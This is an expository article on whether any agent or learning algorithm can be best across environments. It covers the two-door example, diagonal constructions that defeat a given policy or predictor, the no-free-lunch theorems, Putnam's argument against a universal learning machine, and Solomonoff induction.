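# Environments that reward or punish particular algorithms, and whether any agent can be the best

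## Agents, environments and what "best" can mean

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot, or a person placing a bet. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards. Researchers in both fields have looked for an agent that is best in some general sense, but they keep finding that for almost any agent, one can describe an environment in which it does badly and a much simpler agent does well. How serious this is depends on what "best" means and on what the environment is allowed to respond to.

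### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors and can open only one. The left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step forever, with no way back. A second environment is identical except that the doors are swapped. Before choosing, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whichever door it opens, it gets the maximum reward in one environment and nothing in the other, so no agent is best in both.

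The example comes from Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it to show that no agent can learn to do well in every environment. Greater intelligence would not help, because the agent learns the one fact it needs only when it is too late to use it.

In the general set-up, the agent takes an action at each step $t$ and receives an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. For a robot, it would include all its camera data and motor commands. A policy $\pi$ maps every possible history to an action or a probability distribution over actions. An environment $\nu$ maps every history and action to a probability distribution over the next observation and reward.

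Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, so Leike multiplies the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the discounts have a finite sum $\Gamma$. The usual choice is $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 95% of the weight falls on the next 300 steps. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

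$$V^\pi_\nu = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\Big]$$

The good door has value 1 and the bad door has value 0. $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy reaches in $\nu$. If the agent knows its environment and there are finitely many actions and observations at each step, some policy reaches that maximum. The difficulty arises when one policy must work in many environments.

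### Policies, programs and decision theories

People use "agent" loosely to mean a policy, a program that computes the policy, or the decision theory behind the program. A policy is in effect an infinite table that lists an action for every history. A program is a finite text, and many programs compute the same policy, because adding a few useless lines to a program doesn't change its policy.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function from the agent program and take computing time into account. While a program is still working out its move, it does nothing, and that inaction is part of its policy. They mention a chess program that would find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. It plays perfect chess in theory, but on a real machine its policy is to do nothing. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine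 can run, because designers control the program.

A decision theory is more general than either. It is a rule that takes a description of a problem and returns an action. Somebody has to supply that description, and the same decision theory can return different actions for two descriptions of the same situation. The simplest such rule calculates the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, objects that this treats the outcome as a function of the action, as in a video game with a controller and a screen. An agent that is part of the world, perhaps with copies of itself elsewhere in it, isn't given such a function. The objection doesn't affect the two-door example, because any agent that knows which environment it is in opens the good door, whatever its decision theory.

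### Five meanings of "best"

Let $M$ be the set of environments that the agent might face. The regret of a policy over $m$ steps is how much less it earns, in plain undiscounted reward, than the best policy for that environment:

$$R_m(\pi,\nu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]$$

| Meaning of "best" | Condition on the policy $\pi$ | Result for the two doors |
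|---|---|---|
| Best in every environment | $V^\pi_\nu = V^*_\nu$ for every $\nu$ in $M$ | No policy qualifies |
| Pareto optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every $\nu$ in $M$ and better in one | Every policy qualifies |
| Best on average under a prior $w$ | $\pi$ maximises $\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^\pi_\nu$ | Open the door that $w$ favours |
| Smallest worst-case regret | $\pi$ minimises $\max_\nu R_m(\pi,\nu)$ | Toss a fair coin |
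| Best in the long run | $V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0$ for every $\nu$ in $M$, where $h_t$ is the history so far | Every policy qualifies |

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement here. If a policy opens the left door with probability $p$, its values in the two environments are $p$ and $1-p$. These sum to 1, so no policy can gain in one environment without losing in the other.

A prior can break such deadlocks by giving each environment a weight before any evidence comes in. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that a policy with the highest weighted average is Pareto optimal, whatever the set of environments. If the prior gives the two doors equal weight, though, every policy still ties at one half, and even a slight difference in the weights determines which door to choose.

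Regret gives a more definite answer. Opening the left door has a regret of zero in the original environment and $m$ in the twin. Choosing a door by coin toss has an expected regret of $m/2$ in each, and no policy can bring the larger of its two regrets below that. A class of problems is usually called learnable if some algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than $m$. These two environments don't meet that standard, because $m/2$ grows in proportion to $m$.

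Worst-case reward is a criterion closely related to worst-case regret. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that don't assign probabilities to some of their hypotheses and pick the policy with the highest expected reward in the least favourable case. In the two-door example, this also leads to a coin toss. But if we add an environment with 0 behind both doors, every policy has a worst-case reward of 0, so the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. Worst-case regret still favours the coin toss, because every policy has zero regret in the added environment.

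The long-run criterion is more forgiving than it looks because it compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present position. Once the bad door has closed, the best anyone could do is 0 and the agent also gets 0, so there is no gap. Leike and Hutter (2015) object in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can satisfy a version of the criterion by walking into a trap. Leike nonetheless concludes, from a longer list of eight notions, that this is the only one that is meaningful in the general problem without depending on a choice of prior.

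### Simplicity as a source of priors

An average under a prior means little unless the weights have some justification. The weights cannot all be equal when there are infinitely many environments, because any equal positive weight adds up to infinity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, therefore give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

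This requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its responses. No algorithm computes $K$ exactly for every object, so any practical use has to approximate it.

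Program length also depends on the universal computer, or programming language, used to measure it, which is called the reference machine. Switching to another reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant is the same for every object, but it may be large compared with the complexity of the objects one cares about.

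A universal prior gives every computable environment some positive weight. Legg and Hutter's version is

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. There is a physical way to picture this, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964: feed the reference machine random coin tosses as its program, and see what comes out. A particular program of $n$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-n}$, so short programs dominate.

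This may go wrong with the twin doors. The two environments are mirror images, so one can be simpler than the other only because of the choice of reference machine. If the program for "left is good" is one bit shorter, that environment gets twice the weight, and an agent that maximises its average under the prior will open the left door every time.

### What an environment can respond to

In the standard model, the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Two agents that take the same actions get the same rewards, even if one reasons carefully and the other follows a fixed list.

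An environment can also depend on what a particular algorithm would have done. Leike and Hutter construct one that behaves normally while the agent acts as a chosen policy $\pi$ would, and gives reward 0 forever after the agent first deviates. The environment's program includes a way to compute $\pi$, and its only information about the agent is the agent's actions, so it is still formally an ordinary environment. It compares any agent's actions with those of $\pi$.

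The situation is different when rewards depend on what the particular agent is likely to do. Aryal and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose driving style other drivers have come to anticipate. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty according to its forecast of the agent's choice. This case led philosophers to ask whether such a test is fair. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea precise by defining extended environments, which receive the agent's policy as an input alongside the history and can therefore simulate the agent.

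One of their constructions shows how far this goes beyond the standard model. At the start, the environment computes what the agent would do if it had just taken action $b$. It gives a reward of 1 if the answer is another action, $a$, and 0 otherwise. After that it gives no reward. Suppose one agent always takes $a$, and a second agent does the same except in the history that the environment simulates, where it would take $b$ again. Neither agent ever takes $b$, so that history never occurs. The two agents would therefore behave identically in any ordinary environment, but in this one the first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0.

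A computable extended environment, as Alexander and colleagues define it, must treat two programs alike if they compute the same policy. An environment that responds to source code doesn't have to. It could give a reward of 1 to programs shorter than a thousand characters and 0 to all others, regardless of what they do. Stranger cases arise when both the agent and the environment have access to code. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which an agent and its universe each contain a reference to the other's program.

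### Punishing a policy by punishing its actions

An environment can single out an agent for bad treatment without inspecting it. Its designer picks any history that the agent's policy can reach and finds out which action the policy takes there. The designer then writes an environment that plays out that history and afterwards gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent takes that action, and 1 forever if it takes any other. The environment contains a finite record and one marked action, but no copy of the agent, and it makes no predictions.

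An environment designed to punish one policy also punishes every other policy that takes the punished action at the same point. It is less effective against a policy that randomises. Its designer can still punish the policy's most likely action, and with two doors the policy then loses at least half of the available reward on average.

Leike and Hutter use the same device in reverse, to show that no rival dominates a given policy $\pi$. If a rival did at least as well as $\pi$ in every computable environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to differ after some history that both can reach. A computable environment could then reproduce that history and give reward 1 forever if the next action is $\pi$'s, and 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ would beat the rival there, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for any $\pi$, so every policy is Pareto optimal in the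 class of all computable environments. Hutter's 2002 theorem remains true for that class, but Pareto optimality no longer distinguishes one policy from another.

The diagonal construction generalizes this kind of punishment by computing what a given algorithm would do and making that the wrong answer. The name recalls Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. Changing the digits along the list's diagonal (the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on) produces a sequence that differs from every sequence in the list. For the two doors, the construction runs the algorithm to find which door it opens, then puts the zeros behind that door. A crude rule such as "always open the other door" then does perfectly.

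To keep this up over an endless series of choices, the environment has to run the algorithm, so the algorithm must be computable and the environment needs at least as much computing time. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, is not computable, so the construction does not work against it in this form, though a designer can still hard-code any one of its actions into an environment. When the algorithm is computable, the program for the environment that defeats it consists of the algorithm plus a short wrapper that reverses its answer. The environment's $K$ therefore exceeds the algorithm's by at most a constant, and a universal prior gives the environment a weight of at least a fixed fraction of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the algorithm's.

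The recipe also requires the environment to target one fixed agent. If the environment instead simulates whichever agent is present and puts the zeros behind the door that agent is about to open, every agent without a source of randomness earns 0, so none of these agents has any regret relative to the others.

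## The no-free-lunch theorems: averaging over every problem

No prior can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, but one can give equal weight to every problem in a finite set. This seemingly neutral choice gives every method the same average score, just as every policy tied at one half when the two doors had equal weight. The results that prove this are called no-free-lunch theorems, and most of them concern machine learning and optimisation.

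### Learning and search

A supervised learning algorithm takes a training set, a list of inputs with their correct outputs (such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog"), and guesses the output for every other input. The target function is the unknown rule that links inputs to outputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected error as targets on which B does. The count weights each win by its size and treats all target functions equally. It scores only inputs outside the training set, because a lookup table gets the others right. The simplest version also uses zero-one loss, which counts each guess as right or wrong and gives no credit for near misses.

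Search is more interactive. The algorithm picks an input, learns the function's value there, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next input, hoping to find a high value or a low one. An engineer who tests one wing design after another is searching in this sense. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$

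$$\sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $f$ runs over all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values, and $d^y_m$ is the ordered list of the first $m$ values that the algorithm finds. Only distinct inputs count, so an algorithm gains no new entry by returning to a point it has already tried. It follows that hill climbing, hill descending and picking inputs at random all do equally well on average at finding a maximum. This holds for any measure of success that depends only on the list of values. Running time is outside the theorem.

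### Proof by counting

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, start with a small example in which somebody predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous mornings. Three days allow eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. A rule that expects the past to continue therefore has the same record across the eight histories as one that expects the opposite.

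In general, suppose there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, which allow $k^n$ functions. After the learner observes the outputs for $m$ inputs, $k^{n-m}$ functions still fit. For any unseen input, each of the $k$ outputs occurs in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions, because the other $n-m-1$ unseen inputs can have any outputs. Any guess is therefore right for $1/k$ of the remaining functions, so the learner's error rate on unseen inputs, averaged over these functions, is $(k-1)/k$.

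A similar count works for search. Consider a deterministic algorithm that never revisits an input, and a list of values $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The algorithm always starts at the same input, so a function can produce the list only if its value there is $y_1$. That value determines the second input, where the function's value must be $y_2$, and so on. After $m$ steps, the list has fixed the function's values at $m$ different inputs, which leaves $k^{n-m}$ possible functions for any such algorithm. If the algorithm could revisit an input, the list would fix fewer values and the count would change.

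The argument extends to agents that act for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the environment is a table that gives an observation and a reward, drawn from a finite set of possibilities, for every history and next action, and that all such tables are weighted equally. The history grows at every step, so the agent never uses the same entry twice. Any sequence of observations and rewards therefore occurs in the same number of tables whatever the policy, so all policies earn the same reward on average.

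### Nineteen inputs and three observations

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. The learner has seen that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion. Exactly $19^{15}$ of them, about 15 quintillion, give each of the 19 possible answers, even though intuition strongly favors $f(0)=0$.

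Most people would guess 0, because $f_1(x) = x$ fits the data. In arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts, so does

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x$$

because the product is zero at all three observed inputs. Its value at 0 is $-352$, which is 9 modulo 19. One might object that a cubic is flexible enough to fit almost anything. There are $19^4 = 130{,}321$ polynomials of degree three or less but only 361 straight lines, and a small family is less likely to fit by accident. But $f_2$, which begins with $x^3 - 4x^2$ when multiplied out modulo 19, also belongs to a family of 361 functions, those of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. This family looks rigged, since Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from a function they had built around the data. They ask what makes it look more rigged than the straight lines do, once the reader sets aside a prior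 liking for straight lines. Formally the two cases are symmetrical: if the truth is $f_1$ the first family predicts well and the second badly, and if the truth is $f_2$ it is the other way round.

Low degree isn't a reliable guide either. The function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 otherwise is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

### Why past success does not help

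Ebtekar and colleagues show that we can't justify preferring straight lines by saying they have worked before, because the same problem arises for sequences of problems. Suppose a learner faces $N$ problems in a row and sees the whole target function of each of the first $m$. If we number the possible functions from 0 to $k^n - 1$, the sequence of problems is itself a function from positions to these numbers, so the counting argument applies unchanged. Of the $k^{(N-m)n}$ ways the sequence could continue, exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ have any given function in the next place, so if all sequences have equal weight, a thousand straight lines in a row are no evidence that the next target is a straight line.

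Evolution is not an exception, even though it presumably began with organisms that knew nothing and produced ones that learn well. In a toy model, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day brings one input $x$, and only the creatures whose function returns $x$ for that input survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all survivors are right on those three. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, one survivor in 19 is right about a new input on day four, the same fraction as on day one. Selection in this model is mathematically the same as updating a prior on evidence, and it has the same limitation.

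A small initial bias changes the outcome. If 1% of the original creatures computed $f_1$ and the rest were spread evenly over all functions, $f_1$ would account for almost 99% of the survivors after three days, and almost 99% of them would survive the fourth. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started with such a bias, because functions that simple molecular circuits can compute would have arisen more often than others. That bias explains how evolution could succeed, but it came from physics rather than selection.

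### Relaxing the conditions on scoring

The choice of zero-one loss matters. In a working paper, Wolpert (1995) reports that under other losses, such as the squared distance between guess and truth, some algorithms have an advantage before any assumption about the target. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1, with equal weight on each. Under squared loss, a guess of one half always has a loss of $1/4$, while a guess of 0 or 1 has a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of $1/2$. Guessing one half does better on average entirely because of the shape of the loss function, without learning anything from the data.

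Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, considers zero-one loss unreasonable for graded forecasts because it treats forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 as equally wrong when the event has the value 1. If the loss is instead the absolute distance between forecast and event, the forecast of 0.9 has the smaller loss in this case, but all forecasts again tie when their losses are summed over both possible values. A forecast $p$ has a loss of $1-p$ if the value is 1 and $p$ if it is 0, which always adds up to 1.

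The theorem requires that training and test data never overlap, and Baxter (1999) objects that this situation has limited relevance to machine learning. If training and test inputs come from the same source, some will recur, and an algorithm that remembers them has an advantage. With three of 19 inputs observed, a random test input is one of those three about 16% of the time. The objection is weaker when there are more possible inputs. Black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels allow $2^{10{,}000}$ inputs, and if these were all equally likely, a learner would almost never see the same one twice.

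### Which weightings produce a tie

Search algorithms can tie even when problems are not all equally likely, so a more common reply, that real problems are not equally likely, is not enough on its own to break the tie. Wolpert and Macready point out that the algorithms still tie when one averages over all ways of assigning a fixed collection of values to inputs. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, credit Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) with showing that some non-uniform distributions also make performance independent of the algorithm. Igel and Toussaint (2004) extended that work. For search, the tie holds exactly when reshuffling a function's values among the inputs never changes the function's probability.

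No weaker condition is enough. Suppose one algorithm tries inputs in the order 0, 1, 2. It sees the values 5, 3, 3 only if the function is 5 at input 0 and 3 at inputs 1 and 2. An algorithm that tries them in the order 2, 0, 1 sees the same list only if the function is 5 at input 2 and 3 at inputs 0 and 1, which is a reshuffling of the first function. If the two functions have different weights, the algorithms see this list with different probabilities, so they will perform differently on some measure of success.

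Few sets of functions meet this condition. The eight functions from three inputs to two values form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of these produce a tie when their functions are weighted equally. Similar wing designs tend to have similar drag, so randomly reshuffling the drag values among the designs would give a function far less plausible than the original. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the engineer's problem.

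Learners tie under a different condition than search algorithms do. If half the weight is on the function that is always 0 and half on the function that is always 1, search algorithms tie because there is nothing to find, but a learner can predict every output from a single example. Learners tie for every possible training set only if every function has equal weight. If a training set omits one input, all outputs at that input must be equally likely, so any two functions that differ only at that input have the same weight. Any function can be turned into any other by changing one output at a time, so all functions must have the same weight.

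These results show that the tie is easily broken, but not which algorithm then does better. Wolpert and Macready note that an algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all functions, of each function's weight times the algorithm's result on it. An algorithm does well when it gets good results on the functions with the most weight. Knowing only that the weights are unequal gives no reason to prefer hill climbing to hill descending, because one also has to know which functions have more weight.

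### A preference for simple functions

Lattimore and Hutter replace equal weights with a universal prior over the functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. They prove that if the learner sees all but a fixed number of the outputs, then for large enough $n$ some algorithm has an average error below one half.

The proof relies on a single function, the one that always returns 1, which is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed positive level as $n$ grows. If all the training outputs are 1, only a fixed number of other functions remain possible, and their weights shrink towards zero. So the algorithm predicts 1 in that case and ensures that it breaks even in all others. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "unfortunately extremely weak".

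A stronger result holds for a second algorithm, which chooses the simplest function consistent with the training data. If the target has a complexity of $C$ bits and the training set is a small random sample of $s$ inputs, the algorithm's error rate is at most about $2C/s$. For a target of 100 bits and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 2%, though omitted constants may add several percentage points. The sample has to be well spread across the possible inputs. If the target is the first bit of a four-bit string and the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest guess is "always 0", which is wrong on every remaining string. The algorithm is incomputable, though data compression can approximate it.

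Search also benefits from a universal prior, but less. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) found only a small advantage. This is partly because functions with one high value and zeros everywhere else are simple, as a program only has to specify the special input. Together, such functions therefore keep a substantial share of the prior's weight, and on most of them no algorithm can do much better than trying inputs blindly.

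Wolpert (2020), in the chapter *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior, which is consistent with the theorems. This is correct, and Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that simplicity is a bias, but defend it as favouring no particular style of structured problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that any prior is universal in the required sense, since even the expectation that the world follows computable patterns is an assumption that could be false. Ebtekar and colleagues also observe that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity by choosing a programming language in which the functions it favours have short descriptions.

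Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue on empirical grounds that real datasets and neural networks share a bias towards low complexity, and that this is why one kind of model can do well in so many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues cite independent support for the claim about networks, a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that in wide networks a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings computes functions that much narrower networks can also compute. The shared bias is a plausible explanation of why machine learning has worked so far, because there is a mechanism for it. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the result on sequences of problems is an objection to using it to justify expecting that success to continue. They propose a form of Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a universal prior, run on a machine that has access to everything the learner already knows.

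### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone, while many standard methods also take a model, which is a set of candidate functions that the user supplies. One such method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training set. Learning theory can show that this is better than picking the candidate with the most errors, whichever model the user supplies. The user's assumptions are all in the model, so the argument doesn't require proof that the world in general is suited to learning.

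This explains how learning theory can coexist with the no-free-lunch theorems. Learning theory typically guarantees that if a function from a small family fits a large random sample, it will probably fit new data about as well. When all functions are weighted equally, this condition is almost never met. For a random function on 19 inputs, the chance that ten observed points lie on a straight line (modulo 19) is $19^2/19^{10}$, or about one in 17 billion. When they do, it is a coincidence, and the next point is no more likely than any other to lie on the line.

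The reply leaves the choice of model open. In the example with 19 inputs, the family of straight lines is the same size as the family of rigged cubics, so a guarantee that depends only on size is the same for both. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, since they claim only that the method is justified once somebody has chosen a model.

### Wolpert's later answer

Critics have long objected that weighting all problems equally describes a universe where learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that algorithms tie there. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021; journal version 2023) replies that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, not an assumption about the universe. Wolpert also gives a version that averages over all possible priors instead of all possible functions. If algorithm A beats algorithm B under some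 priors, it must lose by a corresponding amount under the others.

Schurz answers that this is the same assumption one level up, and the arithmetic supports him. With two possible functions, a prior gives weight $p$ to one and $1-p$ to the other, and averaging evenly over all values of $p$ gives each function a weight of one half. In general, averaging evenly over all priors gives the uniform prior again. Wolpert's version does show that "the weights are not equal" is too weak a premise to favour any algorithm, but it gives no independent reason to regard all priors as equally credible.

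Wolpert also stresses that the theorems equate only the averages of two algorithms, which can still differ in how often and by how much each beats the other. A might beat B by nine points on one function and lose by one point on each of nine others. The averages agree, yet somebody who fears large losses relative to a rival could reasonably choose A. Wolpert calls this a head-to-head distinction and speculates that it may one day justify common practices such as cross-validation, which chooses between methods by testing them on held-out data. Wolpert adds that it is no reason to prefer A on the usual Bayesian account of rational choice.

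The theorems therefore rule out an advantage on average when all problems are weighted equally, provided that learners are judged by zero-one loss on unseen inputs and searches never repeat a point. They also have a consequence that doesn't depend on problems being equally likely. Suppose a learner sees at most half of the inputs of a function with two possible outputs, and its score counts all inputs equally. Averaged over all functions, it errs on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least a quarter. There must be some function on which its expected error is at least a quarter, while an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns that function makes no errors on it.

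## A sequence built to defeat a given predictor

The no-free-lunch theorems compare averages, so they show that every learner has bad cases but not what those cases look like. When the learner is a computer program, the diagonal construction gives an explicit worst case. Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each bit before seeing it. If each bit is the opposite of the guess, the sequence is computable and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

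### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a version of this argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for the probability of the next observation given the earlier ones. Putnam argued that such a formula should eventually pick up any pattern a computer could generate, because scientists would, and that it should be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it.

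Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short proof that no formula meets both conditions. The proof constructs a sequence one bit at a time. If the formula gives a 1 in the first position a probability above one half, the first bit is 0. Otherwise it is 1. Each later bit is chosen the same way, given the bits before it. A computer can generate the whole sequence, but the formula never gives the true next bit a probability above one half.

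Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, each bit of the sequence is set to the opposite of its guess. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. Ones are now ahead, so it guesses 1 and the second bit is 0, which restores the tie. The resulting sequence is 101010..., and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A rule that guesses 1 first and then always the opposite of the last bit predicts this sequence perfectly, but it gets every bit of 000... wrong, while the majority rule gets every bit of that sequence right.

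One could combine the two by starting with the majority rule and switching rules after every mistake. The combination makes no mistakes on 000... and only one on 101010..., but it gets every bit of 11001100... wrong. In a radio talk the same year, Putnam drew the general conclusion that for every learning machine there is another that learns everything the first can and more, so there is no cleverest learning machine.

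Carnap replied that physicists would never consider some of Putnam's patterns, such as a law that singles out the prime-numbered positions. He wanted to consider only laws under which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The majority rule still fails under this restriction, because the sequence that defeats it, 101010..., follows such a law. But a computer can list all the deterministic laws of this kind and learn any of them, so a sequence that defeats this predictor has to be less regular.

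Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that still fits the data, so they will eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg answers that Putnam is comparing a general approach with a specific method. If a computable rule determines which hypotheses get proposed, the scientists' procedure is itself a computable predictor, and a sequence can be built to defeat it too.

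### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that these worst cases need not be much more complicated than the predictors they defeat, so they can't be dismissed on those grounds. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant, as with the environments that defeat a computable agent. Randomising raises the predictor's success rate only to about one half, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

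Legg says a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A simple predictor can therefore learn some very complex sequences. For example, the rule "always guess 0" learns a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it is supposed to learn.

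Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this minimum, with a complexity of roughly $n + 2\log_2 n$. Its program contains $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce output forever. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have produced $k+1$ bits each, then copies the next bit from one that matches the data so far. Once $k$ is large enough, only the programs that produce output forever can produce $k+1$ bits, and one of them generates the sequence. No algorithm can calculate $h$ for every $n$, so the predictor has to store it, which takes up most of its length.

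The sequences that require such complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. If some program produces the $n$th bit of a sequence within $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$, then a single short predictor can learn the sequence by trying all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. This is hopeless in practice, since there are about $2^{101}$ programs to try by the hundredth bit. But for any fast predictor, there is a sequence that defeats it and is about as quick to compute as its guesses, because reversing a guess takes almost no time.

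Legg's last theorem shows that if a system of axioms proves no false statements of the form "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", then for large $n$ it can't prove any statements of that form, even though some are true. If it could, a program could search through all possible proofs in the system and output the first predictor proved to learn these sequences. The search program would need only the axioms and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, so the predictor would have a short description. But any predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about $n$, which is a contradiction when $n$ is large.

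Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, the limit is around $n = 1000$ bits, which is only 125 characters of text. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also extends the results to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to predict its rewards.

### Counting the sequences a method can learn

Putnam's argument constructs, for each predictor, one sequence that defeats it. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, asks how common failure is, without assuming any probabilities. The answer also covers incomputable methods. If a method eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, its guesses from then on match the remaining bits, so the finite string of bits before that point determines the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite strings, so each method learns only countably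 many sequences and fails to learn uncountably many.

This standard is strict, since a predictor fails if it makes one mistake in the first ten bits, one in the next hundred, one in the next thousand, and so on. Belot therefore also considers a weaker standard, which allows mistakes to continue forever as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Each method then learns uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in the topological sense that they form a meagre set. One can picture this as a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, the first trying to make the method succeed and the second trying to make it fail. If the sequence so far has 500 bits, the second player adds 500 more, each the opposite of what the method would guess, so at least half of all the guesses are wrong. The second player can do this on every turn, so the share of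 mistakes never shrinks to zero. If the method is computable, so is this strategy.

Every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and learns none of the same sequences. So no method learns every sequence that other methods learn.

A set of sequences can be rare in this sense and still be probable. Sequences in which the share of ones approaches one half also form a meagre set, because the second player could keep adding long runs of ones, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. So although Belot's result shows that covering many sequences doesn't mean a method succeeds on most of them, it doesn't imply that a predictor will probably fail.

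### Solomonoff induction

One way out is to give up computability, as Solomonoff induction does. In its simplest form, it starts with a universal prior that gives each program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. It then discards each program whose output contradicts the data. The probability it gives each possible next bit depends on how much of the remaining weight belongs to programs that predict it.

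Suppose a program of 100 bits generates the sequence. This program has weight $2^{-100}$ and never drops out. Whenever the predictor gives the true next bit even odds or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after 100 such mistakes at most $2^{-100}$ is left, and all of it belongs to the correct program. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 such mistakes, however long the sequence is.

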